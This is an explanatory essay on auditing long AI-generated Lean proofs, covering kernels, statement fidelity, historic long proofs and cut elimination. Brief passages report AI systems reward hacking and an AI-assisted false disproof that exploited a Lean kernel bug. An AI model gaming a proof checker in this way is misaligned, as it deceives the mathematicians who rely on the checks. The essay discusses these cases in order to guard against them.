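# Auditing Long AI-Generated Formal Proofs

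## What a formal proof is and what an audit must establish

A formal proof is a mathematical proof written in a fixed logical language, with every step spelled out so that a computer program can check it against stated rules. People have written formal proofs for decades, but slowly, and mostly of theorems that mathematicians already accepted. In 2026 AI systems began to write them in bulk, and a few run to millions of lines. One of these, released by Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic on 20 November 2026, is a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. No person can read such a proof from end to end, so an auditor has to decide whether to believe it without reading it all, and should be able to say exactly what that belief rests on.

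### Written arguments and formal proofs

An ordinary proof proceeds by steps of reasoning from statements its readers already accept to the statement its author wants to prove. The accepted statements ultimately rest on axioms, which mathematicians assume without proof. Authors almost always start from earlier theorems rather than from the axioms, and they usually prove smaller results along the way, called lemmas, which they can then cite without proving them again.

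A proof in a journal is a written argument, in prose and formulas, for a trained reader who can supply the steps that the author left out. A phrase like "by a standard argument" may stand for a page of work. Leaving steps out is efficient, but it depends on readers filling them in, which they often can't do. No researcher can check every result that new research builds on, so mathematicians tend to rely on papers by people they know or in journals they trust. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes this situation as a "trust bottleneck".

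In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the fundamental rules of logic. A person could in theory do the checking by hand, but there are far too many steps, so people use software called a proof assistant to write and check formal proofs. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians and the one most used for AI-generated mathematics.

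### From source text to kernel

Here is a complete Lean theorem. It states that adding a natural number to itself gives an even number.

```
import Mathlib

theorem double_even (n : ℕ) : Even (n + n) := by
  exact ⟨n, rfl⟩
```

The top line loads Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems. A name follows the keyword `theorem`. The name has no logical force, so Lean would still have accepted this theorem if the author had called it `TheRiemannHypothesis`. Then `(n : ℕ)` introduces an arbitrary natural number n. The statement is between the next colon and `:=`, and everything after `:=` is the proof.

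The proof is short because Mathlib defines `Even m` to mean that there is some number r with m = r + r. To prove that such an r exists, it is enough to give one and show that it satisfies the equation. The angle brackets contain the number n and `rfl` (for "reflexivity"), which proves an equation whose two sides are the same.

Lean processes this text in two stages, which the Spanish technology site Xataka compares to bookkeeping and auditing. A large, extensible program called the elaborator translates what the author typed into a minimal formal language. For the theorem above, the elaborator has to work out that the brackets must contain a proof of existence, which property the number r should have, and that the plus sign means addition of natural numbers and not of, say, matrices. The result looks roughly like this (the plus signs expand further):

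```
fun n => @Exists.intro ℕ (fun r => n + n = r + r) n (@rfl ℕ (n + n))
```

The kernel, the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects each finished proof, then calculates what each piece proves. The `rfl` piece proves n + n = n + n. `Exists.intro` requires a proof that the chosen number has the stated property. When the kernel puts n in place of r, that property becomes n + n = n + n, which `rfl` proves. Together, the pieces prove that there is an r with n + n = r + r. The theorem's statement, `Even (n + n)`, looks different, so the kernel unfolds `Even`, replacing it with its definition, gets the same statement, and accepts the proof. If the proof had used n + 1 instead of n, the two sides of the equation would have differed and the kernel would have rejected it.

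Because of this division, most of the software can be wrong without much harm. The command `exact` is a tactic, one of the many small programs that build proofs for the author. Tactics can have bugs, and so can the AI system that wrote the text, but neither can get a false theorem accepted as long as the kernel checks the finished proof correctly. The kernel is only a couple of thousand lines of code, according to the lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*. However, the elaborator translates the statement as well as the proof, so someone who reads only the source text is trusting that the formal statement means what the text seems to mean.

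An author can also leave a hole in a proof by writing `sorry`, which makes Lean accept the theorem provisionally, with a warning. Such holes are useful for sketching a long proof before filling it in. overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* introduces `sorry` with a theorem that 2 = 2 whose whole proof is `sorry`. The command uses an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove any statement. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used by its lemmas, and according to the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* a finished proof should depend on no axioms beyond three standard ones. If `sorryAx` is on the list, a proof is missing, possibly from a lemma hundreds of files away.

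### Mathlib and autoformalization

Almost all mathematics in Lean builds on the library Mathlib. Hales says it has nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, in 2.5 million lines of code from more than 700 contributors. A proof that needs the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a basic fact about vectors, can cite it from Mathlib. For an auditor, the definitions matter at least as much as the theorems. Many people have already looked at Mathlib's definition of `Even`, for example, but perhaps nobody has looked at a new definition of even numbers supplied by the proof's author.

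Until recently, people turned written arguments into formal proofs by hand. In Spektrum's *Beweisprüfer und KI*, Floris van Doorn of the University of Bonn estimated that this took several days or even weeks for a one-page textbook proof, assuming all the necessary concepts were already in the computer. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In autoformalization, an AI system reads ordinary mathematical text and writes the formal version. Hales says it became a practical tool in 2026. In September 2025, the company Math Inc. still needed people to step in whenever its system got stuck on the prime number theorem. A year later, Anthropic announced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

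The word covers two jobs that go wrong in very different ways. One is finding a proof of a given formal statement. Failure there is harmless because the kernel rejects bad proofs, so an AI system can make a million bad attempts without reducing anyone's confidence in a good one. The other job is translating the statement itself, and no kernel can catch a mistake there. The lecture notes give an example that compiles. A theorem named `primes_are_odd` takes a number p, assumes that p is prime and that p equals 4, and concludes that p is odd. No prime equals 4, so the assumptions contradict each other, and anything follows from a contradiction. The proof is valid, but it doesn't show that primes greater than 2 are odd.

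### Buzzard's four questions

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code attached, and people disagreed about what the code was worth. Some took it as a guarantee. Others pointed out that Lean had recently had a serious bug, and that AI systems are prone to "reward hacking", meeting the test they are given in some way its designers did not intend. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who has led a community project to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean since 2024, answered both camps on 12 November in a post on his blog, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). His view is that Lean code carries an important signal, but that AI-generated code has to pass some tests before anyone can extract it. He arranged the tests as four questions:

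1. Is the formal statement the right one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove exactly that statement?
4. Does the proof exploit a flaw in Lean?

To show how a formal statement can be wrong, Buzzard gives this version of Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. It looks right and compiles, but it is false because natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot this error, since the statement is only a line or two of code. But some target statements (the formal sentence to be proved, together with all the definitions it uses) are much longer. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, and its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have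 carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases of the theorem. He writes that by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

That is real evidence, but it covers only one kind of error. Nobody can prove the faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a proof would rule out that kind of error. A proof does not rule out a statement that is too weak, like the one about primes equal to 4. It also does not rule out code that is about something else. Xena reports that for around 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem of the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

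Compiling means running Lean over every file, so that each theorem passes through the elaborator and the kernel. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, he put them in a sandbox, an isolated environment, because code of unknown origin could in principle delete his files. His machine then ran out of memory. He told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the work until he had seen it compile, and got temporary access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where it compiled.

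Whether the code proves *exactly* the intended statement is a separate question from whether the statement is right, because a person reads source text and the kernel checks something else. The Lean community warns that Lean's syntax is flexible enough for an author to override the standard definition of the natural numbers and then prove a sentence that only looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. It is also easy to confuse stating with proving, since Lean will compile a definition that names the statement 2 + 2 = 5. An auditor can guard against both problems by writing the target statement in a separate, clean file that imports only trusted definitions, and having a program compare it with the theorem the code actually proves. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that volunteers ran this comparison for the Riemann hypothesis with two independent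 tools.

Lean's kernel is software, and it has had soundness bugs, which let a checker accept a proof of something false. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) describes one that he and his colleagues fixed in July 2026 after an AI-assisted "disproof" of a famous open conjecture had exploited it. Such bugs would be only a small worry with a human author. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in the official Lean Language Reference, distinguishes honest proofs, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are constructed to trick the user or exploit a bug, and it classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. That seems the right default, because a system that has learned to get proofs accepted may find a loophole instead of an argument, even if no one intended it to. The main defence is to run independent checkers, separately written programs that do the kernel's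 job, on a plain data file holding the finished proof.

### What machines can settle and what needs a person

Machines can handle compilation entirely, provided someone pays for enough computing power. They can also compare statements once a person has fixed the statement to compare against. Independent checkers largely guard against flaws in Lean. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a bug in one checker is unlikely to be present in another. People must still judge how independent the checkers are. July's false disproof also got past an outdated version of a second checker because of an unrelated bug.

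According to its manual, Lean can establish that a statement has a proof, but not that it is the statement somebody intended. Someone who knows what mathematicians mean by their words has to judge whether the formal statement matches that meaning. AI systems can help by translating the formal statement back into prose, or by proving consequences that ought to follow from it.

Buzzard's four questions do not settle whether anyone understands the proof, which is a fifth question. All four answers can be yes while nobody knows why the theorem is true. According to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge said that he presented a complete argument before mastering much of the mathematics around it, and that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages. In a statement reproduced by ITHome (2026), the Lean and Mathlib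 communities expressed full confidence in the proof and said they looked forward to work that will help explain its new ideas.

If a proof has passed the other tests, not understanding it is little reason to doubt that the theorem is true. But people usually want more from a proof than truth. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Simons Foundation that journals judge whether a paper is correct and whether it is interesting, and that Lean checks only correctness, so it will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35. Fermat's Last Theorem is the reverse case, because mathematicians had understood a proof for about thirty years when Anthropic formalized it. Buzzard commented that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, as reported in The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. An AI system can write an explanation of a proof that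 no person has understood, but that explanation is a new written argument that the kernel has not checked, so it needs its own audit.

### How long the proofs are

Line counts are a rough measure. Proof assistants differ in how much fits on a line, and AI-generated code tends to be wordy. Math Inc.'s proof on sphere packing in 24 dimensions, for example, shrank from about 500,000 lines to about 200,000 after pruning. The figures for Lean proofs also exclude the parts of Mathlib that the proofs depend on. Written arguments are measured in pages, which don't convert into lines at a fixed rate. The longest one in the table is OpenAI's claimed proof that Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics, has a rigorous mathematical foundation. OpenAI had not released the proof when Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* described it.

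| Proof | Written by | Size | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A textbook proof | People | 1 page; days or weeks to formalize by hand | Spektrum |
| Yang–Mills existence (written argument) | OpenAI's model | 1,147 pages | Hindustan Times |
| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions | Math Inc.'s AI system | About 500,000 lines, later about 200,000 | Hales |
| Kepler conjecture | People, over about 20 work-years | About 500,000 lines | Hales |
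| All of Mathlib, for comparison | Over 700 contributors | 2.5 million lines | Hales |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 11 days | 13 million lines; 30,300 intermediate theorems | The Next Web |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge with Claude | 17 million lines | Lean and Mathlib communities |

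## Why reading every step does not scale

Mathematicians had trouble checking long proofs well before AI systems wrote any. The older cases are useful to an auditor because the conditions were close to ideal. The readers were experts, had years to check the proofs, and could ask the authors what a passage meant.

### How people checked three long proofs

The four-color theorem says that four colors are enough to color any map without giving neighboring countries the same one. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976, using a computer to check a large number of special cases. Some mathematicians thought this was cheating, according to *Welcome to the maths lab* (Thomas, 2004). Others worried that nobody could confirm by hand what the machine had calculated. Reading never removed that worry, but a later proof with a program of under 3,000 lines helped, as did the formal proof that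 Georges Gonthier then wrote in the proof assistant Coq.

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced their proof of the Kepler conjecture in August 1998, and the *Annals of Mathematics* invited Hales to submit it. The proof had 250 pages of conventional argument and over 3 gigabytes of code and data. Hales, Harrison and colleagues (2009), in *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture*, count well over 50,000 lines of programs by Hales and another 137,000 by Ferguson. Most journals use one to three referees, but the *Annals* appointed twelve, who did much of the work in a seminar that ran for three years. They could not inspect all the code, so they checked particular assertions and tried to reconstruct the reasoning behind each step.

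The referees gave up after four years. The chief referee, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that he was 99% certain the proof was correct. Robert MacPherson, an editor of the *Annals*, told a meeting at the Royal Society that wherever the referees looked they had found things just as Hales described, but that the whole proof was too much to look at. Thomas reports that he summed up the effort as "We failed". The 99% expressed an expert's confidence after sampling a proof and finding nothing wrong, not a measured error rate. Such confidence has some value, but it is hard to compare with another expert's 99%.

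Hales's full proof of the Kepler conjecture appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission and without complete certification from the referees. In *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024), Hales recalls that the referees "became exhausted and quit", and that he started a formal proof partly to bypass them. He announced this project, called Flyspeck, in January 2003, and a large collaboration finished it in 2014.

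Flyspeck offers rare evidence of what the referees had missed. *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) reports that the project corrected hundreds of small errors. The most significant was an incomplete argument in the "main estimate", the most technically demanding part of the text. It was found while the proof was being rewritten in more detail for formalization, and the 2009 revision had already repaired it. So the referees were right about the theorem but missed a gap in the hardest part of the proof. The team formalized a heavily rewritten version, so Flyspeck did not certify the original proof, and the team says it cannot vouch for the 1998 text or its code.

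Nobody ever refereed the whole proof of the classification theorem, which lists the finite simple groups, the pieces from which all finite groups are built. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, an address to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Gorenstein (1978) expected the finished proof to fill at least 5,000 journal pages, of which about 4,000 existed. He had no doubt that the existing pages contained many local errors, which he thought "humanly impossible to avoid" in very long papers, and he wondered who would accept such a proof. He said that most of his colleagues had been rushing to finish, with little time to look back.

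Mathematicians generally took the classification of finite simple groups as proved from around 1980. The proof runs to over 10,000 pages in about 500 articles by more than 100 authors, according to the online magazine Plus. Solomon writes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that some of those articles cited others that never appeared in print. Over the next twenty years, people found gaps in the proof. Most were easy to fix, but one took Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith seven years. They closed it in 2004 with two books totaling 1,221 pages, according to the American Mathematical Society's *Book Review*.

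Group theorists had been using the theorem all that time. In an extract reproduced in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*, Aschbacher says that methods relying on the classification have settled virtually all the major problems that were open in the field before 1980. For more than two decades, much of the field relied on a proof with a gap that took 1,221 pages to fill. A project to write out the whole argument in one place began in the early 1980s, and by 2018 it had published seven of twelve planned volumes.

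### How well people judge proofs

These histories do not show how often a competent reader misjudges a proof, because nobody knows how many errors the readers missed. Experiments give a better estimate, though they use much shorter proofs.

Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013), in *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, showed 109 research-active mathematicians a purported proof in undergraduate calculus and asked whether it was valid. The mathematicians disagreed substantially. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the proof, and those who rejected it were more confident than those who accepted it. All of them presumably knew the calculus, so the most likely explanation is that they had different standards for what a proof may leave out.

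A single argument is weak evidence, and a later study found more agreement. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, gave 94 mathematicians five arguments. There was a strong consensus that the typical ones, which used standard methods, were valid. The mathematicians split over a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, both of which they regarded as unusual. These results are reassuring for ordinary mathematics, but less so for an auditor, whose material is far from typical.

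*The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) collects over 5,000 proofs that language models wrote for more than 1,000 competition problems, each marked correct or incorrect by a person. OpenAI's GPT-5 judged such proofs with 90.8% accuracy, which the paper describes as on par with human performance. By that measure, a capable judge gets about one verdict in eleven wrong, even on short competition proofs. This figure is rough because the human verdicts used to measure accuracy will also contain mistakes.

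First Proof is the closest thing to an experiment on research mathematics. Mathematicians set its questions from their own work and have not published the answers. *First Proof* (2026) introduced the first batch of ten questions in February. Anyone could try them, but the organizers did not grade the attempts. They designed the second batch as a proper benchmark, and created, tested and graded it between March and June (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026). Four AI systems attempted ten problems. One run failed for technical reasons, and at least two specialists refereed each of the remaining 39 submissions.

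For seven of the ten problems, at least one submission earned one of the two highest grades, "essentially flawless" or "requires minor revisions". These counts come from the survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026), which discloses that nine of its authors developed or led one of the four systems. The counts reflect the best submissions, but referees had to read the weaker ones too. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026), which reused the referees' reports to test automatic checking, discarded every proof from one system on the organizers' advice because each contained so many errors. It also added a preliminary step to check whether a proof was about the assigned problem at all.

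Experts do not always agree on whether an AI-generated proof is correct. In *RMA* (2026), which describes an AI system for research mathematics, at least three mathematicians independently judged the solutions to each First Proof problem without knowing which system had written which solution. For the first batch, the paper recorded a solution as correct if every expert accepted it, incorrect if every expert rejected it, and inconclusive otherwise.

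Reading every step takes a lot of expert time. The 39 submissions for ten problems required 78 reports, two for each submission. For the third batch, released on 14 October 2026, the organizers recruited thirty experts, even though they had chosen problems with known solutions of at most twelve pages. The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released that month would need 1,444 reports at two each.

### Reading time and missed errors

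Two rough calculations show how quickly things get worse with length. Their inputs are assumptions, so the results are only as good as those.

The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 48,000 hours to read it, or 24 years at 2,000 hours a year.

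Ten seconds a line is probably too little. The proof in the previous section that n + n is even is a single line, but understanding it requires remembering how Mathlib defines `Even` and what the angle brackets do. At a minute a line, reading the whole proof would take about 145 years. Twenty-four people reading at ten seconds a line could finish in a year, but each would see only about 4% of the proof. The independent checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in just under 28 minutes.

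Much of the reading would also be wasted. Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle* quotes Alpöge calling the Lean code "full of garbage obviously" and suggesting that much of it could turn out to be unnecessary. A reader starting from the top could not tell which parts were unnecessary.

The second calculation is about mistakes. Suppose that after careful refereeing a written argument still contains, on average, one undetected fatal error per 10,000 pages, where "fatal" means that nobody can repair the proof. Suppose also that each page carries the same small risk, independently of the others. Then the chance that n pages contain no fatal error is

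(1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ ≈ e^(−n/10,000).

For a paper of 166 pages this is about 98%. For 10,000 pages, roughly the length of the classification, it is 37%. The same quality of reading that makes a long paper trustworthy leaves a very long one more likely wrong than right. The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Assumed rate of undetected fatal errors | Chance of none in 166 pages | Chance of none in 10,000 pages |
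|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 pages | 85% | 0.005% |
| 1 per 10,000 pages | 98% | 37% |
| 1 per 100,000 pages | 99.8% | 90% |

Nobody knows which row is right. The essay *Mathematical mistake/error-rates limit our understanding of rare risks* finds little beyond anecdote about how often published proofs are wrong. Davis (1972) already treated proof-reading as a matter of chance, arguing that the operations a reader performs in following a proof succeed only with some probability.

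The two histories above are weak evidence that fatal errors are much rarer than errors in general. Flyspeck corrected hundreds of mistakes in a proof with about 300 pages of text, or roughly one per page, and none of them was fatal. Mathematicians closed the worst gap in the classification, though it took seven years. But with only two proofs, the chance that neither had a fatal error would be over a third even at a rate of one per 10,000 pages. Both proofs are also famous partly because they held up. Wu-Yi Hsiang claimed a proof of the Kepler conjecture around 1990 too, but Hales published counterexamples to claims in Hsiang's proof.

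The assumption of independence is wrong, and it could make the formula's estimate too low or too high. Errors probably cluster in the difficult passages, which makes an error-free proof somewhat more likely than the formula implies for a given average error rate. But readers also get tired, so they are unlikely to read page 9,000 as carefully as page 9.

The formula does not apply to the Riemann proof, which exists as Lean code and has no conventional write-up. The 250,000-page figure that circulated in the press cannot be used instead, because Alpöge has since said that it was a joke.

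### What changes when an AI system is the author

The most obvious change is volume. The classification took over 100 authors several decades to write, so in principle readers could keep up. By Alpöge's account, serious work on the Riemann hypothesis began on 6 October 2026 and reached a proof on 16 November. The proof took about six weeks to produce and would take 24 years to read. Better refereeing cannot close a gap that large, and recruiting more referees would not help much, since some research areas have fewer than a dozen specialists.

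When a person writes a proof, a referee can often use the prose to decide where to look, because a vague sentence or a sudden change of notation may mark a step that the author never properly worked out. A language model can write a wrong step as smoothly as a right one. Even before language models, readers could miss errors in plausible arguments. Nautilus' *In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be* includes a warning from Vladimir Voevodsky, who became worried about the reliability of mathematics after confirming an error in his own work. He said that a technical argument from a trusted author "is hardly ever checked in detail" if it is hard to check and resembles arguments known to be correct. Language models are very good at producing arguments that resemble known ones. In First Proof's third batch, referees score correctness and exposition separately, which should make it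 harder for good writing to hide a bad step.

Voevodsky's other condition, a trusted author, affects how mathematicians judge proofs. In interviews reported in *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated six arguments, supposedly by other mathematicians or by undergraduates. Their evaluations of identical arguments changed with the stated author. The study is small, but judging a proof partly by its author is sensible, because an expert who skips a step can probably fill it in. Nobody yet has comparable grounds for guessing which skipped steps an AI system could fill in.

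Readers can also question a proof's author. In their 2009 revision, Hales and colleagues state that Ferguson and Hales take full responsibility for every possible error in the original proof. The two could answer questions about it because they knew why each piece was there. Alpöge says he cannot do the same for all of the Riemann proof. A reader can ask Claude instead and may well get a useful answer, but that answer would also need an audit.

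### The social defense of proof

An old argument holds that proofs too long to read step by step should not trouble mathematicians much, because such reading was never what made theorems reliable. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) made this argument in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* to attack program verification, the effort to prove mathematically that software is correct. On their account, a proof begins as a claim, and people gain confidence in it by discussing it, simplifying it, and using the theorem in their own work. Bad proofs tend to drop out, and the theorems that survive are very probably true. Proofs about programs get no such treatment, so the paper concludes that verification could not do for software what proof does for mathematics.

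In a 1977 version of their paper, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis tell of American and Japanese topologists who reached contradictory results and exchanged proofs to look for the mistake. Each group had a strong motive to read the other's work closely, and that kind of reading is probably the best check mathematics has without machines.

Careful reading by experts was always scarce. The 1979 paper estimated that mathematicians published some 200,000 theorems a year. It conceded that "only a tiny fraction" come to be widely understood and believed, in a passage quoted in Koenig's *Social Processes and the Design of Programming Languages* (2014). In 2020, even Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, had to ask the formalization community to check one of his proofs because, Spektrum reports, nobody else knew the area well enough. The check took half a year, and the proof was correct.

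Most of the process disappears when nobody reads the proof. People can't simplify or teach an argument they haven't followed. They can still use the theorem, since that requires only the statement, and if it were false, some consequence might eventually contradict a known result. But this is a weak test of the proof. Mathematicians successfully used the classification of finite simple groups for twenty years while its proof had a serious gap, because the theorem was true anyway. A second proof by other methods would be better evidence. The *Annals* said it hoped to encourage such proofs for computer-assisted results after its experience with the Kepler conjecture.

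The argument is a much weaker objection to machine checking now than when it was made. It assumed that people would go on reading the proofs that matter, but the Riemann hypothesis so far has no readable proof. A 1979 *Letter to the Editor* answered the paper, and a later comment on that letter credits the paper with excellent observations but says it drew the wrong conclusions about verification, partly by targeting the most naive advocates.

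One of those observations still applies in full. The 1977 version opens with the logician J. Barkley Rosser challenging anyone who offers a precise definition of correctness to say how they intend to show that it matches the intuitive idea. No checker can show this, and Rosser's challenge is essentially Buzzard's first question.

The social process also still works for shared software and definitions. Thousands of people rely on Lean's kernel and Mathlib's basic definitions, which belong to the trusted base, meaning everything that has to be right before anyone should believe an accepted proof. These users have strong reasons to complain when something is wrong, so the kernel and basic definitions get the repeated, self-interested scrutiny that De Millo and his colleagues described. Definitions introduced for a single AI-written proof do not get this scrutiny.

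## How lemmas multiply and where the chain ends

Readers have to deal with a proof's cross-references as well as its length. To check a step, you look up the lemma it cites, then the lemmas cited in that lemma's proof, and so on. This kind of regress arises in logic, in the research literature and inside single long proofs, but it is infinite only in logic.

### Carroll's regress, citations and lemmas

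In 1895 Lewis Carroll published a short dialogue, "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", in the philosophical journal *Mind*. Achilles shows the Tortoise an argument in the style of Euclid:

- A: Things equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- B: Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.
- Z: Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts premises A and B but not the conclusion Z. Achilles asks him to accept a further premise, C: if A and B are true, then Z is true. The Tortoise accepts C but still not Z, and asks for another premise stating that Z follows from A, B and C. Every rule Achilles adds becomes another premise that needs another rule, so no finite list is long enough. The usual lesson is that someone must eventually apply a rule of inference rather than add it as another premise.

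Chains of citation are a different problem. In 2019 Kevin Buzzard told Vice that he was worried about papers that openly cite unpublished work. A new proof might cite 20 papers, one of them with 1,000 pages of dense reasoning, which many mathematicians will take on trust if a respected senior colleague has used it. Buzzard did not think anyone had ever known the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in full detail. Such a chain is finite, but it is too long for one person to check, nobody records which links someone has checked, and it may end in a paper that never appeared.

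Formalization can end such a chain, because every citation has to lead to something the checker has accepted. Anthropic has done this for Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom says it has done the same for the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry that mathematicians have been building since 2005. Mehta writes in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that the company's AI agents turned about 7,654 pages of interlinked results into some 16 million lines of checked code.

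The chain of lemmas inside a single formal proof is also finite. The proof is a finite text, and the kernel lets a theorem cite only results it has already accepted, so no lemma can rest on itself, even indirectly. Tracing citations down from any lemma therefore eventually leads to axioms and basic definitions. Tracing every route is difficult because there can be vastly more routes than lemmas.

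### A chain of 31 lemmas

A dependency graph has a point for each lemma or definition, with arrows from each one to the lemmas and definitions it uses.

Suppose that, for every n, anyone who can reach rung n of a ladder can reach rung n + 1. Call this Lemma 0. Lemma 1 is that anyone who can reach rung n can reach rung n + 2, and its proof uses Lemma 0 twice, first at n and then at n + 1. Lemma 2 is that anyone who can reach rung n can reach rung n + 4, and its proof uses Lemma 1 twice. Each later lemma doubles the number of rungs again by using the previous lemma twice.

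| Lemma | Rungs climbed | What its proof cites | Copies of Lemma 0 after unfolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | Lemma 0, twice | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | Lemma 1, twice | 4 |
| 3 | 8 | Lemma 2, twice | 8 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Lemma 9, twice | 1,024 |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | Lemma 29, twice | 1,073,741,824 |

The dependency graph is a line of 31 points, and the proofs contain 60 citations. Someone who checks each lemma once reads 31 very short proofs. Unfolding a proof means replacing each citation with the full proof of the cited lemma until no citations are left. Unfolding the proof of Lemma 30 produces over a billion copies of the proof of Lemma 0.

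A reader who follows every citation to the bottom and rereads each lemma whenever it comes up would go through 2³¹ − 1 proofs, or about 2.1 billion. At ten seconds each, this would take 680 years without a break. Checking everything behind a step means doing all this reading if you keep no record of what you have already checked.

No rewriting can remove the gap between the two versions. *Algorithmic Introduction of Quantified Cuts* (2014) proves this for a similar family of statements. Any lemma-free proof of the nth statement is longer than 2ⁿ, while the length of the proofs with lemmas grows only in proportion to n.

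### What it costs to remove lemmas

Logicians call it a *cut* when a proof establishes an intermediate claim and then uses it. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (Aryal, 2026) gives a small Lean example that proves a ≤ c + 1 from a ≤ b and b ≤ c by first proving a ≤ c. To eliminate the cut, you replace the use of a ≤ c with its proof. If a proof never uses a claim, eliminating the cut deletes the claim. If it uses the claim once, the claim's proof moves to where it is used. If it uses the claim many times, each use gets its own copy of the proof.

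In 1935 Gerhard Gentzen proved that one can eliminate every cut from a proof in standard systems of logic. His procedure replaces a cut on a complicated claim with cuts on its parts. A cut on "B implies D", for example, becomes a cut on B and a cut on D. The parts keep getting simpler, so the procedure must stop. Lemmas in these systems therefore make proofs shorter and easier to organize, but they never make anything new provable.

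In 1979 Richard Statman and Vladimir Orevkov showed how much shorter lemmas can make a proof. The ladder lemmas make it exponentially shorter, and pasting in copies of lemmas lengthens a proof at most exponentially. Full cut elimination can lengthen it far more, because it also has to remove lemmas about how to build bigger lemmas.

To see how this works on the ladder, call a number x *strong* if, from any rung you can reach, you can climb 2ˣ more. Then 0 is strong, by Lemma 0. If x is strong, so is x + 1, because climbing 2ˣ rungs twice means climbing 2ˣ⁺¹. So the strong numbers form a second ladder, on which you can always go up by one, and the same trick works again. Call x *very strong* if y + 2ˣ is strong for every strong number y. Then 0 is very strong, and if x is very strong, so is x + 1.

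Each new level takes only a few lines to define but adds another exponential. Five levels reach rung 65,536. A sixth reaches rung 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶, a number with nearly 20,000 digits, which a proof without lemmas can reach only one rung at a time.

*Unsound Inferences Make Proofs Shorter* (2016) uses a family of statements, due to Statman, whose proofs with cuts (lemmas) grow only polynomially. No *elementary* function bounds the size of their smallest cut-free proofs. Elementary functions are those that some tower of exponentials of fixed height can bound, such as 2ⁿ or 2 to the power 2ⁿ. Removing lemmas can therefore lengthen a proof faster than any such tower.

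### Boolos's curious inference

In "Don't Eliminate Cut" (1984), as Aryal describes it, the logician George Boolos gave a valid inference that can be derived in a few pages with lemmas. Any derivation without them would be too long to write down in the physical universe.

His better-known example, from "A Curious Inference" (1987), has five premises about a function f and a property D. In ordinary notation they are:

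- f(n, 1) = 2
- f(1, x + 1) = f(1, x) + 2
- f(n + 1, x + 1) = f(n, f(n + 1, x))
- 1 has D
- If x has D, then x + 1 has D

The conclusion is that f(5, 5) has D. This is obvious to a person, because every whole number has D and f(5, 5) is a whole number. But f(5, 5) is enormous. The premises make f(1, x) equal to 2x, f(2, x) equal to 2ˣ, and f(3, x) equal to a tower of x twos. Even f(5, 3) is a tower of 65,536 twos.

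The obvious argument generalizes about *every* property that 1 has and that always passes from a number to the next. First-order logic cannot express this, because it can generalize about objects but not about their properties. *Mathematical Proof Assistants for Teaching Logic* (2026) puts the shortest cut-free first-order derivation at around f(5, 5) steps, and notes that allowing cuts would not help, because the lemma needed is not a first-order statement. So the curious inference is not purely a case of cut elimination, since the proof's length also depends on which lemmas the logic can express.

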